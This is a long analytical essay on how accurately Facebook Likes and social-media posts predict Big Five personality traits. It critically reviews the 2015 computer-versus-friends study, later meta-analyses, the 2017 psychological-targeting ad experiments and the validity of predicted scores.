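A fitted model always gives the same output for the same list of Likes, so its correlation needs correcting only for error in the self-report. On that basis, the computer's corrected correlation of 0.56 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.53, which means the correction adds only 0.03 to the computer's figure, compared with 0.15 for the friends'.

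The correction partly answers the objection that ten questions can't capture what a friend knows. The 0.49 estimates how well friends would have done on a form with no random error. Without the correction, the short form would have put them much further behind the computer.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the value used for the friends' reliability, which is difficult to determine. Rohrer's team, which included Kosinski and Stillwell, could not calculate it from their data because the app had stored only totals across questions and raters. In the example above, the friends' corrected correlation would be 0.43 with a reliability of 0.70, but 0.57, level with the computer, with a reliability of 0.40.

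Estimating the reliability of a two-question score narrows the range. In a 20-question scale with an internal consistency of 0.90, pairs of questions correlate about 0.31 on average, so a score based on two of them has a reliability of about 0.47. If friends answer as consistently as people do about themselves, their corrected correlation is 0.52. But users in Rohrer's sample were rated by 2.45 friends on average, and a single friend would probably have done a little worse. So 0.49 is a fair estimate, though the computer's lead of 0.07 is about as large as the uncertainty in the correction.

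The correction also means that the 0.56 can't be compared directly with the 2013 model's uncorrected 0.43 for openness, which becomes 0.61 when corrected. The apparent improvement from 0.43 to 0.56 may come entirely from the correction.

### A trained model and untrained friends

Youyou and colleagues trained the model on some people's self-ratings and then scored it on how well it predicted the self-ratings of others. Friends had no such training, and the form asked them to describe the person rather than predict how the person would fill in a questionnaire.

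Suppose a woman is late for everything but considers herself well organised. A friend who rates her low on conscientiousness is right, but the study counts the rating as an error because it differs from her own. If her Likes resemble those of other people who consider themselves organised, the model gives her a high score, and the study counts that as a success. Rohrer and colleagues point out more generally that a friend's report can be accurate and still disagree with a self-report, and that the two can agree while both are wrong.

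Rohrer and colleagues found that people rated their own openness about half a standard deviation higher than their friends rated it. Such self-flattery lowers the correlation only when some people exaggerate more than others, because raising everyone's self-rating by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged.

Self-ratings are also flawed because people tend to judge themselves against those around them, so a messy student in a dormitory of even messier ones may feel tidy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All* describes a later study by Youyou, Kosinski, Stillwell and H. Andrew Schwartz of whether friends and partners have similar personalities. To try to avoid this problem, the researchers measured personality from digital behaviour instead of questionnaires. The 2015 comparison judged the model by its agreement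 with self-ratings, so if the model had correctly rated such a student as messy, that would have counted as an error.

In the press release, Kosinski attributes the computer's advantage to its ability to draw on a vast amount of information, while people "give too much weight to one or two examples". This is plausible, but part of the advantage comes from the model applying one rule to everybody. Each participant had a different friend as rater, and some friends are generous with "Very Accurate" while others rarely use it. These differences distort the ranking of participants even if every friend knows the person they rate well. The correction for unreliability doesn't necessarily remove this problem, because a generous friend is generous on both questions about a trait and so looks consistent.

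Averaging over several friends would remove some of it. The formula used earlier for accumulating Likes applies to judges too. The press release implies that the 0.49 is for a single friend, and the correlation between two friends' ratings of the same person was 0.38. The average of two friends' ratings should then correlate with self-ratings at

$$\frac{0.49 \times \sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.38}} = 0.59$$

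Two friends together would therefore do slightly better than the computer with 227 Likes, and about as well as a spouse.

### Agreement between judges

Two computer judgments of the same person correlated at 0.62, compared with 0.38 for two friends' judgments. To get two computer judgments, Youyou and colleagues randomly split the Likes into two halves and trained a separate model on each half to predict the same self-ratings.

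Comparing two models, each built on half of the Likes, is more like splitting one questionnaire in half than asking two acquaintances. The models use different pages, but they predict the same scores by the same method, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If each half of the Likes mainly revealed whether someone was a man or a woman, the two models would agree closely about neuroticism, on which women score higher on average, even though neither could distinguish one woman from another. The 0.62 is therefore good evidence that the predictions don't depend on a few particular pages, but weak evidence that they are correct.

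People who know someone can judge them accurately and still disagree, because they see that person in different settings. Someone may be more talkative at home than at work, for example, so a sister's ratings and a colleague's would have a low correlation even if both accurately described what they had seen.

### Predicting other facts about a person

Youyou and colleagues also used personality scores from computers, friends and the participants themselves to predict 13 outcomes, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's scores predicted every outcome except life satisfaction better than friends' ratings did. They also predicted four outcomes better than self-ratings did: substance use, field of study, Facebook activity and the size of the person's friendship network.

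This test matters because the model wasn't trained on the outcomes, and because many of the outcomes were self-reported, which should have favoured self-rated personality.

A score computed from Likes can carry information that isn't about personality. Suppose that people who like beer brands tend to be extraverted. The model then gives those pages positive weights for extraversion, and its extraversion score will predict drinking partly because it includes Likes for beer. Likes also reveal gender, which can help the scores predict field of study because men and women tend to choose different subjects. Two of the four outcomes that the computer's scores predicted better than self-ratings, Facebook activity and network size, come from Facebook, as do the Likes.

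### What Likes and friends each add

The most informative figures in the study are about the people who had both kinds of judgment. They use partial correlation, which measures the relation between two variables after removing what each shares with a third. For the computer's score C, the friend's rating F and the self-rating S, it is

$$r_{CF \cdot S} = \frac{r_{CF} - r_{CS}\,r_{FS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CS}^2)(1-r_{FS}^2)}}$$

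With self-ratings held constant, the correlation between the computer's judgments and the friends' was only 0.07. Among people who describe themselves as equally extraverted, the computer's score barely helps predict a friend's rating.

The other two partial correlations are much larger. Hogan Assessments reports that friends' ratings correlated 0.42 with self-ratings when the computer's judgments were held constant, and the computer's judgments correlated 0.38 with self-ratings when friends' ratings were held constant. So each set of judgments contains information about the self-rating that the other lacks. For example, a friend may have watched someone dominate a dinner party, while the person's Likes may include obscure poets that the friend has never heard about.

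Combining the computer's judgment with a friend's therefore predicts self-ratings better than using either alone. A friend's rating that correlates 0.49 with self-ratings leaves 76% of the variance in self-ratings unexplained. The computer's partial correlation of 0.38 means that it explains about 14% of that remainder, so the two together would correlate about 0.59 with self-ratings. Adding the computer's judgment to one friend's rating improves accuracy about as much as adding a second friend's rating.

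The same figures give some reason to doubt the headline result. For any single trait, if two judges have rated the same people, the one with the larger partial correlation must also have the larger ordinary correlation. The friends' partial correlation was 0.42, against 0.38 for the computer. These are averages over five traits, so the inference is not exact, but it suggests friends did at least as well as the computer among the people both had judged. Many of those people may have had far fewer than 227 Likes.

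The correlation of 0.07 is also evidence against the idea that the model can detect where people's self-image is wrong. If Likes and friends both revealed faults that people don't admit to, the computer's and friends' ratings would still be clearly correlated after holding self-ratings constant, but they barely are. The correlation could also be this low because self-ratings are accurate and only the separate errors of the computer and the friends remain, but then there would be no self-deception to detect.

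The reviewer for Hogan Assessments concludes that Likes mostly reflect identity (how people see themselves) and have little to do with reputation (how others see them). On this view, the model links one kind of self-description to another. But the weak connection to reputation may be due to the model's training rather than the Likes themselves. Youyou and colleagues trained the model only on self-ratings, so it gave weight to whatever predicted those ratings. A model trained on friends' ratings might find signs of reputation in the same Likes.

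According to the study's press release, the researchers conceded that people may remain better than computers at judging traits that leave no digital footprint or take subtle thought to recognise.

### The opposite result in a 2024 meta-analysis

Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, pooled research on human judges and research on computer predictions, and found higher correlations for the human judges. Across 30 samples, in which raters judged 24,124 people, human judgments correlated with self-reports at between 0.38 for neuroticism and 0.57 for openness. The average correlation for computer predictions was 0.30, based on 534 results from 42 studies.

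The human judges in the 2024 meta-analysis were probably rating people from their digital traces, rather than close friends filling in a form from memory, as in the 2015 study. An earlier review by the same researchers, *Human and computer personality prediction from digital footprints* (2019), describes this research as asking whether people can judge someone from their digital traces. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* lists the usual material as nicknames, profile images and social media posts. The differences between traits also fit this explanation. In Rohrer's data, friends agreed with self-ratings most on extraversion, which is easy to see in company, and openness ranked near the bottom. In the 2024 meta-analysis, openness ranked highest, as one would expect if raters were looking at profiles, where people display their tastes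 and interests.

Averaging is one likely reason that raters with only a profile to look at could match people who know the person. Researchers often show each profile to several observers and correlate their average rating with the self-report. *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?*, a study of strangers watching short videos, warns that this can inflate accuracy and uses single observers' ratings to correct for it. The effect can be large. In an example with invented values, if each rater's ratings correlate 0.30 with the self-report and 0.20 with every other rater's, the average of ten raters correlates 0.57 with the self-report. How much of the 0.38 to 0.57 is due to averaging depends on how many of the pooled studies averaged ratings.

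Still, the human figures in the two papers are close, since the 0.49 for Facebook friends falls within the other paper's range of 0.38 to 0.57. The ranking reverses because the computer figure is 0.56 in one paper and 0.30 in the other.

Youyou and colleagues obtained the 0.56 under favourable conditions. They had one of the largest datasets in the field and a long questionnaire, reported accuracy at 227 Likes, and corrected the result for unreliability. Hinds and Joinson's 0.30 is an average over published models that used different traces and methods. In their analysis of what affected the results, data from Facebook, X, the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, videos and smartphones were all associated with lower accuracy. The 0.30 is also close to the uncorrected average of 0.34 that the 2013 Likes model achieved across the five traits. So the two papers don't contradict each other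 on computer accuracy. A model with plenty of data about a heavy Facebook user can match self-ratings better than one friend does, but a typical published model does a good deal worse.

Neither paper compares people and computers on equal terms. In the 2015 paper, friends could rely on years of acquaintance, while the model used only Likes. The 2024 paper's averages for people and computers come from separate bodies of research, in which they mostly judged different individuals from different material. A fairer test would give a stranger and a model the same profiles, after letting the stranger practise on a few hundred profiles with the self-ratings attached.

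## Accuracy across studies, for one person and for a large audience

Besides the 0.30 in *Digital data and personality*, most of the estimates that pool many studies of computer predictions come from the psychologist Davide Marengo and colleagues at the University of Turin. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) reports average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* (Settanni, Azucar and Marengo, 2018) averages the traits within each study and pools 18 independent results, which gives a correlation of 0.34 for personality. It also reports 0.37 for psychological well-being and 0.29 for intelligence, which only three studies had examined.

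In *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, Marengo and Montag (2020) combined 107 correlations from 23 studies, using only Facebook data, and again found a pooled correlation of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.43).

### How independent the estimates are

The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Two thirds of the papers in the 2020 analysis came from the pool that Azucar and colleagues selected in 2018. More importantly, 17 of its 23 studies used myPersonality data, so the 0.34 mainly describes myPersonality volunteers. Two more studies shared a small dataset, and only four had their own data, from between 62 and 565 people. The results of those four differed widely. One that used profile activity averaged 0.08 across the five traits, and one that combined activity, text and demographic details averaged 0.67.

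Marengo and Montag tested whether accuracy depended on the data source and found that the source explained almost none of the variation. About 89% of the variation lay between studies, including studies that shared a source, which suggests that researchers' choices of method and traces matter a great deal. But one large source and five small ones are too few to show that the source doesn't matter.

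Some of the pooling rules also favour high accuracy figures. Marengo and Montag used the best model for a trait when a study had tried several. Where studies overlapped, Settanni and colleagues kept the one with the widest range of traces, and they found that a wider range goes with higher accuracy.

Marengo and Montag found that larger studies tended to report higher correlations, which is the opposite of the pattern publication bias usually produces. If journals mostly published statistically significant results, small studies would tend to report higher correlations than large ones, because a small study needs a higher correlation to reach significance.

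### What goes with higher accuracy

Correlations were higher in studies that used demographic details such as age and gender, by 0.24 in the 2020 analysis and by 0.23 in the analysis by Settanni and colleagues. They were also higher in studies that combined several kinds of trace, such as Likes and text, by 0.24 and 0.19 respectively.

Age and gender are related to personality, so adding demographics should improve predictions somewhat. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that, in the analysis by Azucar and colleagues, demographics especially improved predictions of agreeableness and neuroticism. Gender probably accounts for part of that improvement, because women and men differ on average in both traits.

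The size of the gain is doubtful, though. Six of the 23 Facebook studies did not test their models on separate people, including the two with the highest average accuracy, 0.67 and 0.66. Those two are the most exposed to overfitting because they also had only a few hundred participants. Both combined demographics, activity and text, so they raise the apparent benefit of demographics and of combining traces. The largest study to use demographics, which had 3,731 users and did cross-validate, averaged 0.22.

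Marengo and Montag found no overall difference in accuracy between studies with and without cross-validation. This doesn't rule out inflated accuracy in the studies without it, because two of those six reported negative correlations for some traits. An ordinary regression's predictions can't correlate negatively with the scores it was fitted to, so the group probably includes some studies that never fitted a model to their participants, and these would hide the inflation in the others.

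More recently, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*. They concluded that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality. That corresponds to an r of about 0.22, well below the r of 0.34 that would correspond to nearly 12%. They also found that a study's reported accuracy depended more on the rigour of its methods than on the type of model or data, which fits the pattern among the Facebook studies.

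### What the correlations mean for one person

A model with an r of 0.30 places 60% of people on the correct side of the median, and one with an r of 0.40 places 63%, by the formula that gave 69% for the computer in the 2015 study. Marengo and Montag cite a correlation of about 0.75 between short questionnaires meant to measure the same trait, so two such questionnaires would place about 77% of people on the same side of the median.

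Many of the mistakes are about people close to the median, for whom being placed on the wrong side matters little. Mistakes about people with extreme predictions can be more serious. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the employer shortlists the 100 whose Likes predict the highest conscientiousness. Even with an r of 0.40, which is higher than the pooled figures for this trait, the shortlist would include only about 27 of the 100 most conscientious applicants by questionnaire, compared with 10 if the employer chose at random. About 23 of the people on the shortlist would be less conscientious than the average applicant.

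The uncertainty about any one applicant is also large. When a model's predictions have a correlation r with the trait, the standard deviation of its errors is √(1 − r²) times that of the trait. At a correlation of 0.40, this factor is 0.92, so the prediction reduces the spread by only 8%. For example, a ten-statement conscientiousness scale might run from 10 to 50, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 8. If an applicant's prediction is one standard deviation above the average prediction, the best estimate of their score is 33, and 95% of such people would score between about 19 and 48.

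Marengo and Montag conclude that predictions from Facebook data aren't accurate enough to assess individuals but may be useful for groups. Better data could improve the 2020 figures, but improving them enough to change this conclusion would be hard, since Novikov and colleagues put the upper limit for such models at 0.42 to 0.48.

### What they mean for a large audience

An advertiser with the same model has an easier task, because it needs an audience that is more extraverted than average on the whole and loses little if many people in it are not.

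The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. For each standard deviation by which a predicted score exceeds the average, the self-report score exceeds it by r standard deviations on average. The people with the highest 10% of predictions therefore have an average self-report score, in standard deviations above the mean, of

$$\bar{z}_{\text{top 10\%}} = 1.755 \times r$$

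At an r of 0.40, the audience's average is 0.70 standard deviations above the population mean, higher than the score of about 76% of the population. The errors about individuals are still as large, but they mostly cancel out in the group's average. In an audience of 10,000, chance would move the average by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

| Source of the correlation | r | Placed on the correct side of the median | Average of the top tenth, in standard deviations |
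|---|---|---|---|
| Perla and colleagues | 0.22 | 57% | 0.39 |
| *Digital data and personality* | 0.30 | 60% | 0.53 |
| Marengo and Montag | 0.34 | 61% | 0.60 |
| Azucar and colleagues, extraversion | 0.40 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Youyou and colleagues, 227 Likes, corrected | 0.56 | 69% | 0.98 |

A model that is a poor way to choose an employee can therefore still be useful for choosing an audience. Its usefulness in practice also depends on whether people respond differently to messages that suit their personality.

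### The 2017 advertising experiments

Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using personality predictions to choose audiences for persuasion. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this use with consumer products in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people.

Facebook let advertisers choose people by their Likes, but not by personality. For each Like in the myPersonality data, Matz and colleagues calculated the average trait scores of the people who had it, then picked the Likes with the most extreme averages. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" marked introverts, and "Making People Laugh" marked extraverts. The researchers used one Like per person and no regression model. They consider the results a conservative estimate because a person's full list of Likes would predict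 personality more accurately.

A campaign for a British beauty retailer showed women ads designed for extraverts or introverts. Each kind of ad went to both an extraverted and an introverted audience, so the ad matched the audience in half of the combinations. A campaign for a crossword app did the same with high and low openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to Facebook users connected with similar games. Matz and colleagues worked out from the myPersonality data that this audience was about a quarter of a standard deviation below average in extraversion. They compared the company's usual ad, which promised "intense action", with a new one that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day.

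These rates, calculated from the counts in the paper, are per 100,000 people reached. "Other ad" means the mismatched ad in the first two campaigns and the company's usual ad in the third.

| Campaign | People reached | Clicks, matched ad | Clicks, other ad | Purchases or installs, matched ad | Purchases or installs, other ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 330 | 331 | 15.1 | 9.8 |
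| Crossword app | 84,176 | 1,523 | 1,109 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 734 | 563 | 374 | 324 |

The abstract's two figures, up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, come from different campaigns. Matching raised purchases by 54% for the beauty retailer but had no effect on its clicks, and it raised clicks by nearly 40% for the crossword app. Matching also did not work for everyone. People low in openness installed the crossword app more than twice as often after seeing the matching ad (0.96% against 0.41%), but people high in openness installed it slightly less often, a difference that could easily be chance.

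In absolute terms the effects are tiny. For the beauty retailer, matching was associated with about five extra purchases per 100,000 women reached. Over the whole campaign, the difference between matching every ad and mismatching every ad would be about 166 purchases. The campaign cost less than £4,000, so an advertiser would care about that difference. *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter* (Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell, 2017) argues more generally that small effects can be valuable if they are reliable.

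### Whether the matching caused the difference

The main objection to the experiments is that Facebook did not assign people to ads at random. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system determined which members of each audience saw which ad, and such systems are designed to reach the people most likely to respond. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), some of them researchers at Facebook's parent company, Meta, call this problem "divergent delivery". The system may show different ads to different kinds of people, so differences in response may reflect the people as well as the ads.

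This could look like a matching effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, whichever ad they see, the half of an audience who often buy cosmetics online make 20 purchases per 100,000 people, and the other half make 5. If frequent buyers are 70% of the people who see the first ad but only 35% of those who see the second, the first ad will get 15.5 purchases per 100,000 people and the second about 10. The first ad then looks about 50% more effective, although neither ad has changed anyone's behaviour.

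Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised this objection in a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the experiments. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain the effects. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because each ad did better with its intended audience. A better ad, or an audience that buys more, can't produce that pattern on its own. Facebook's delivery would have to favour the introverted ad in one audience and the extraverted ad in the other. The result also held after the researchers adjusted for age. The objection is harder to rule out for the puzzle game, which had only one audience, and the new ad may just have been more appealing. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this wasn't the whole explanation.

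Even so, the paper's figures give reasons for concern. In the crossword campaign, the matching ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience, while the mismatched ad reached only 8,926. Costs per install imply that about $240 was spent on the matching ad and $100 on the other. An even random split would not produce such a difference. In the beauty campaign, women clicked on matched and mismatched ads at the same rate, so the entire difference in purchases arose after they reached the retailer's website. About 4.6% of clicks on matched ads led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% for mismatched ads. The matched ads may have put visitors in the mood to buy, or the two kinds of ad may have brought in different kinds of shopper.

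Facebook's own test tools would not have settled the question. Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe the tools that platforms offer for comparing ads as only "ostensibly" randomising delivery. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using them to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings, since delivery will affect the results there too. The tools can therefore help a retailer choose an ad, but they don't answer the psychological question. Burtch and colleagues describe another kind of test, which compares people eligible to see an ad with a control group that sees none. Running this test for every combination of ad and audience would show how many purchases each ad had caused among the people who got it, although those people could still differ from one ad to the next.

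Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the results refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this in *Reply to Sharp et al* and maintained that the effects are robust.

Researchers can avoid the delivery problem by showing every ad to every participant. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* did this with iPhone ads that a language model wrote to suit particular traits. Participants rated the ads that matched their openness or extraversion as more effective. For the extraverted ad, participants were willing to pay $33 more for the phone with each additional standard deviation of extraversion. The corresponding increase for openness, $19, was not statistically significant.

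An advertiser who has only predicted scores would get less than this. If the $33 applies evenly across the scale, the top tenth by predicted extraversion would be willing to pay about $23 more than average at r = 0.40, and about $13 more at r = 0.22. These amounts are also only what people said they would pay, without having to spend anything. Perla and colleagues found that personality-tailored messages had negligible effects on actual behaviour across the studies they pooled. After they controlled for flaws in design and evaluation, the combined effect of predicting personality and tailoring messages to it approached zero.

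## Whether a predicted score behaves like the measured trait

Researchers usually judge these models by how well their predictions agree with a questionnaire, but a predicted score is a new measure, and agreement with an older one is only one test of it. Among primary-school children, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Ranking a whole school by shoe size would agree fairly well with a reading test, but it wouldn't help you compare how well two children in the same class read.

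*Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory* (Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2019) sets out the tests that psychologists apply to a new measure. The examples here are for a predicted extraversion score.

| Test | What a good measure does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent validity | Agrees with other measures of the same trait | People with high predictions also score high on a questionnaire |
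| Reliability | Gives consistent results | Someone's spring posts and autumn posts lead to similar scores |
| Discriminant validity | Stays distinct from measures of other traits | The score isn't largely a measure of agreeableness |
| Criterion validity | Predicts what the trait should predict | People with high scores have more friends |
| Incremental validity | Adds to what other measures reveal | The score predicts number of friends better than age and gender alone do |
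| Content validity | Draws on evidence of the trait and nothing else | Likes for parties count, but Likes that only reveal age don't |

Most of the 220 papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed tested only convergent validity. None tested incremental validity, and only one approached discriminant validity. One paper measured both retest reliability and criterion validity in the conventional way, but it predicted personality from recordings of brain activity.

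Bleidorn and Hopwood see a precedent in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychiatric questionnaire from 1943. Its developers chose statements solely for how well they separated groups of people with different diagnoses. A Likes model selects pages in much the same way. The questionnaire separated the groups well, but its scales shared statements, and some statements had no clear connection with the disorder. Researchers began calling the scales by number because they weren't sure what the scales measured.

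### How close predictions come to a questionnaire

Novikov and colleagues drew their upper limit of 0.42 to 0.48 from 24 papers that reported separate training, validation and test phases and gave usable results. Two Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9 on the same trait. Novikov and colleagues also cite Carlson and Herdman's advice not to replace a measure with one that correlates with it below 0.5. Under that advice, none of these models would be an acceptable substitute for a questionnaire.

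These limits are the best published results that Novikov and colleagues found credible, so a better model could exceed them. They set aside higher figures from three studies, each based on fewer than 300 people, because of unclear methods or erratic results. But the 0.48 for openness comes from a study they list as reporting corrected correlations, so the uncorrected figure would be lower.

Two questionnaires also have an advantage over a model in how well they agree, because the same person fills in both and can flatter themselves in both. Ratings by people who know someone well typically correlate with that person's self-reports at 0.40 to 0.60, according to *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014). The best models' correlations with self-reports are near the bottom of that range.

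### Stability over time

Park and colleagues tested more than convergent validity. They trained a model on the Facebook posts of 66,732 myPersonality users and tested it on 4,824 others, for whom r averaged 0.38. To measure stability, they made a separate prediction from each six-month period of a person's posts. Predictions from consecutive periods correlated at 0.70 on average, ranging from 0.62 for neuroticism to 0.76 for conscientiousness. When a year separated the two periods, the average fell to 0.61. These figures are about what a short questionnaire achieves.

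Novikov and colleagues say in their abstract that predicted traits are less stable than self-reported ones, but in their conclusion they say this has been tested too rarely to settle the matter. Their review covers only papers from 2017 onwards, so it leaves out Park's results.

Stability alone is weak evidence that a score measures personality, because a model that detected only gender would give most people the same score every year. Scores based on Likes also look more stable because Likes accumulate. Someone's list in 2012 includes most of what they liked in 2010, so two scores based on the full list will be similar even if the person's new Likes are quite different. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using different posts for each period.

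### Correlations among predicted traits

In Park's test sample, the average correlation between different traits, ignoring the sign, was 0.19 for questionnaire scores and 0.29 for predicted scores. The largest increase was between conscientiousness and agreeableness, which correlated at 0.17 in the questionnaires and 0.44 in the predictions. Predicted conscientiousness therefore correlated more strongly with predicted agreeableness than with self-reported conscientiousness (0.37).

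Random error in the questionnaires explains part of this gap, because it weakens the correlations between measured traits. But if both scales had a reliability of 0.75, correcting for this error would raise the correlation only from 0.17 to 0.23.

Novikov and colleagues found the same pattern in two other studies that reported these correlations for both predicted and measured traits. They also describe a study of software developers in which two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in five predicted traits. If the traits had been unrelated, any two dimensions would have accounted for 40%.

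The main reason is probably that models use the same evidence for several traits. A Like for "Hello Kitty", for example, affects the predictions for four of the five traits. In Park's data, people who wrote "great" and "wonderful" tended to score higher on both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and people who swore scored lower on both. Bleidorn and Hopwood recommend that researchers generally avoid using one indicator for several traits. Park and colleagues agree that this could make the scores more distinct but expect it to reduce accuracy.

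If a psychologist finds that predicted conscientiousness is related to health, the overlap between predicted traits makes it hard to tell which trait is responsible. The overlap may not matter to an advertiser.

### Links to life outcomes

Park and colleagues also compared how predicted and self-reported trait scores correlated with 14 other measures, including life satisfaction, impulsiveness, politics and friends' ratings. With five traits, this gave 70 pairs of correlations. The two correlations had the same sign in 60 pairs, and most of the exceptions were close to zero. The self-reports had significantly stronger correlations in 21 pairs, perhaps partly because many of the other measures were self-reports too.

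A noisier measure of a trait should have weaker links with outcomes. If a prediction P is related to an outcome O only through the trait, its expected correlation with the outcome is

$$r_{PO} = \frac{r_{PS} \times r_{SO}}{R_S}$$

where S is the self-report and R its reliability. The last column of this table applies the formula to Park's figures, assuming a reliability of 0.75.

| Trait and outcome | Self-report | Prediction | Expected for prediction |
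|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and life satisfaction | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Openness and liberal politics | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Extraversion and number of Facebook friends | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness and recent visits to a doctor | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The first two predictions behave roughly as a noisy measure of the trait should. But predicted extraversion is more than twice as closely related to number of friends as expected, so it probably reflects something about friends besides extraversion. For example, people with a large audience may write differently regardless of how extraverted they are. Predicted conscientiousness goes with more visits to a doctor, while self-reported conscientiousness goes with slightly fewer. This mismatch was among the largest in the 70 pairs, so chance may exaggerate it.

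### The demographic shortcut

Some of the extra information in a predicted score may be about age and gender. Likes predict both very well, and both are related to personality, so a model can predict personality better than chance just by inferring users' age and gender.

Suppose that half the people in a sample are women, and that women average 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism. These values are invented. For a difference of d standard deviations, the correlation between gender and the trait is

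$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{4.16}} = 0.20$$

If age is unrelated to gender and correlates 0.15 with neuroticism, the two together reach √(0.20² + 0.15²), or 0.25. The 2013 model had an r of 0.30 for neuroticism. If it used age and gender fully, its accuracy among people of the same age and gender would be only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30^2-0.25^2}{1-0.25^2}} = 0.17$$

Using demographics as a shortcut matters less for traits weakly related to them. If age and gender together correlated at only 0.10 with openness, removing their contribution would lower the 2013 model's r from 0.43 to 0.42.

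Personality does differ on average by age and gender, so it isn't always a fault for a model to use them. But an advertiser who can already choose an audience by age and gender gains only from what the model adds beyond them, and an employer who ranks applicants by predicted neuroticism is partly ranking them by gender.

A predicted trait score that partly reflects age or gender can also look better at predicting life outcomes than it should. In *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media* (2017), age and gender scored 0.28 at predicting income, while the Big Five questionnaire scored 0.04. A predicted score that mostly reflected age could therefore predict income better than the questionnaire without measuring the trait at all.

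Nave, Minxha and colleagues (2018), in *Musical Preferences Predict Personality*, measured how much musical preferences add to demographics in predicting personality. They asked myPersonality users to rate 25 short pieces of music they were unlikely to have heard before. In the largest group, of 17,904 people, the ratings predicted openness with an r of 0.25 and the other traits with an r of 0.11 to 0.16. The ratings predicted openness, extraversion and agreeableness significantly better than age and gender did, but not neuroticism or conscientiousness. Adding the ratings to age and gender improved the predictions for all five traits.

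Nave and colleagues then used a stricter baseline, which also included how much each person liked music in general. Knowing which particular pieces someone liked raised r by 0.09 for openness and 0.08 for extraversion. The increase was 0.03 for neuroticism, 0.02 for agreeableness and 0.01 for conscientiousness, though the increase for conscientiousness could easily be chance. So musical taste helps predict openness and extraversion beyond demographics, but it adds very little for the other three traits.

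These figures don't apply directly to a model that uses all of a person's Likes, which contain much more information about both personality and demographics. A simple check would be to calculate r within narrow groups, such as women aged 20 to 24. Bleidorn and Hopwood similarly recommend training a model on a random sample and then checking it in different demographic groups.

Predictions can also add information to other people's judgments. In Park's data, the predictions still correlated 0.35 with self-reports when friends' two-question ratings were held constant. The predictions correlated 0.24 with the friends' ratings, and the average figures imply that this falls to about 0.13 when self-reports are held constant, compared with 0.07 for Likes in the 2015 study. Posts may reveal slightly more than Likes about how other people see someone, but both correlations are low.

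### Predicting answers instead of traits

A trait score adds up answers to quite different statements. Someone may be the life of the party but rarely start a conversation. Stewart and colleagues (2022) found that models using individual questionnaire answers predicted life outcomes more distinctively than models using whole traits, and concluded that narrow features of personality often explain a trait's links with those outcomes.

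In *Targeting Item‐level Nuances Leads to Small but Robust Improvements in Personality Prediction*, Hall and Matz (2020) used digital traces to predict people's answers to each questionnaire statement and then combined the predictions, instead of predicting the extraversion score directly. They used LASSO and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The item-level approach did better than direct prediction in nine of ten comparisons, with average improvements of 4.25% for one method and 1.69% for the other. If these percentages refer to r, the larger improvement would raise an r of 0.40 to about 0.42.

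With plain linear regression, predicting the trait score directly would give the same result as predicting each answer and adding the predictions, because the page weights for a sum of answers equal the sum of the weights for each answer. Predicting answers separately can help with LASSO, because it selects pages for each statement. LASSO might drop a page that predicts only whether someone talks a lot from a model of the whole trait, but keep it in a model of that one answer. However, single answers are less reliable than trait scores and therefore harder to predict, which may be one reason the gain is small.

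### Programmes for fuller validation

One of Bleidorn and Hopwood's nine recommendations is to ask experts whether the most predictive Likes or words have a plausible connection with the trait. In one early study of 167 Facebook users, neuroticism correlated 0.18 with the length of a person's surname, which is probably a coincidence. Experience with the psychiatric inventory suggests that indicators with an obvious connection to the trait are more likely to work in new samples. But researchers who drop every surprising indicator may lose some that work and could improve their understanding of the trait.

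Novikov and colleagues found one study, by Lynn and colleagues, that compared the text a model relied on with the text two personality researchers had marked as revealing. The two overlapped more than chance would predict for openness and agreeableness, but not for the other three traits. For those three, the model may have used signs of personality that the researchers missed, or evidence of something else.

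Bleidorn and Hopwood also recommend measuring several traits in several ways, for example with Likes, self-reports and friends' ratings, and comparing all the correlations. Each measure of extraversion should correlate more strongly with the other measures of extraversion than with measures of other traits. Park's predicted conscientiousness failed a version of this test.

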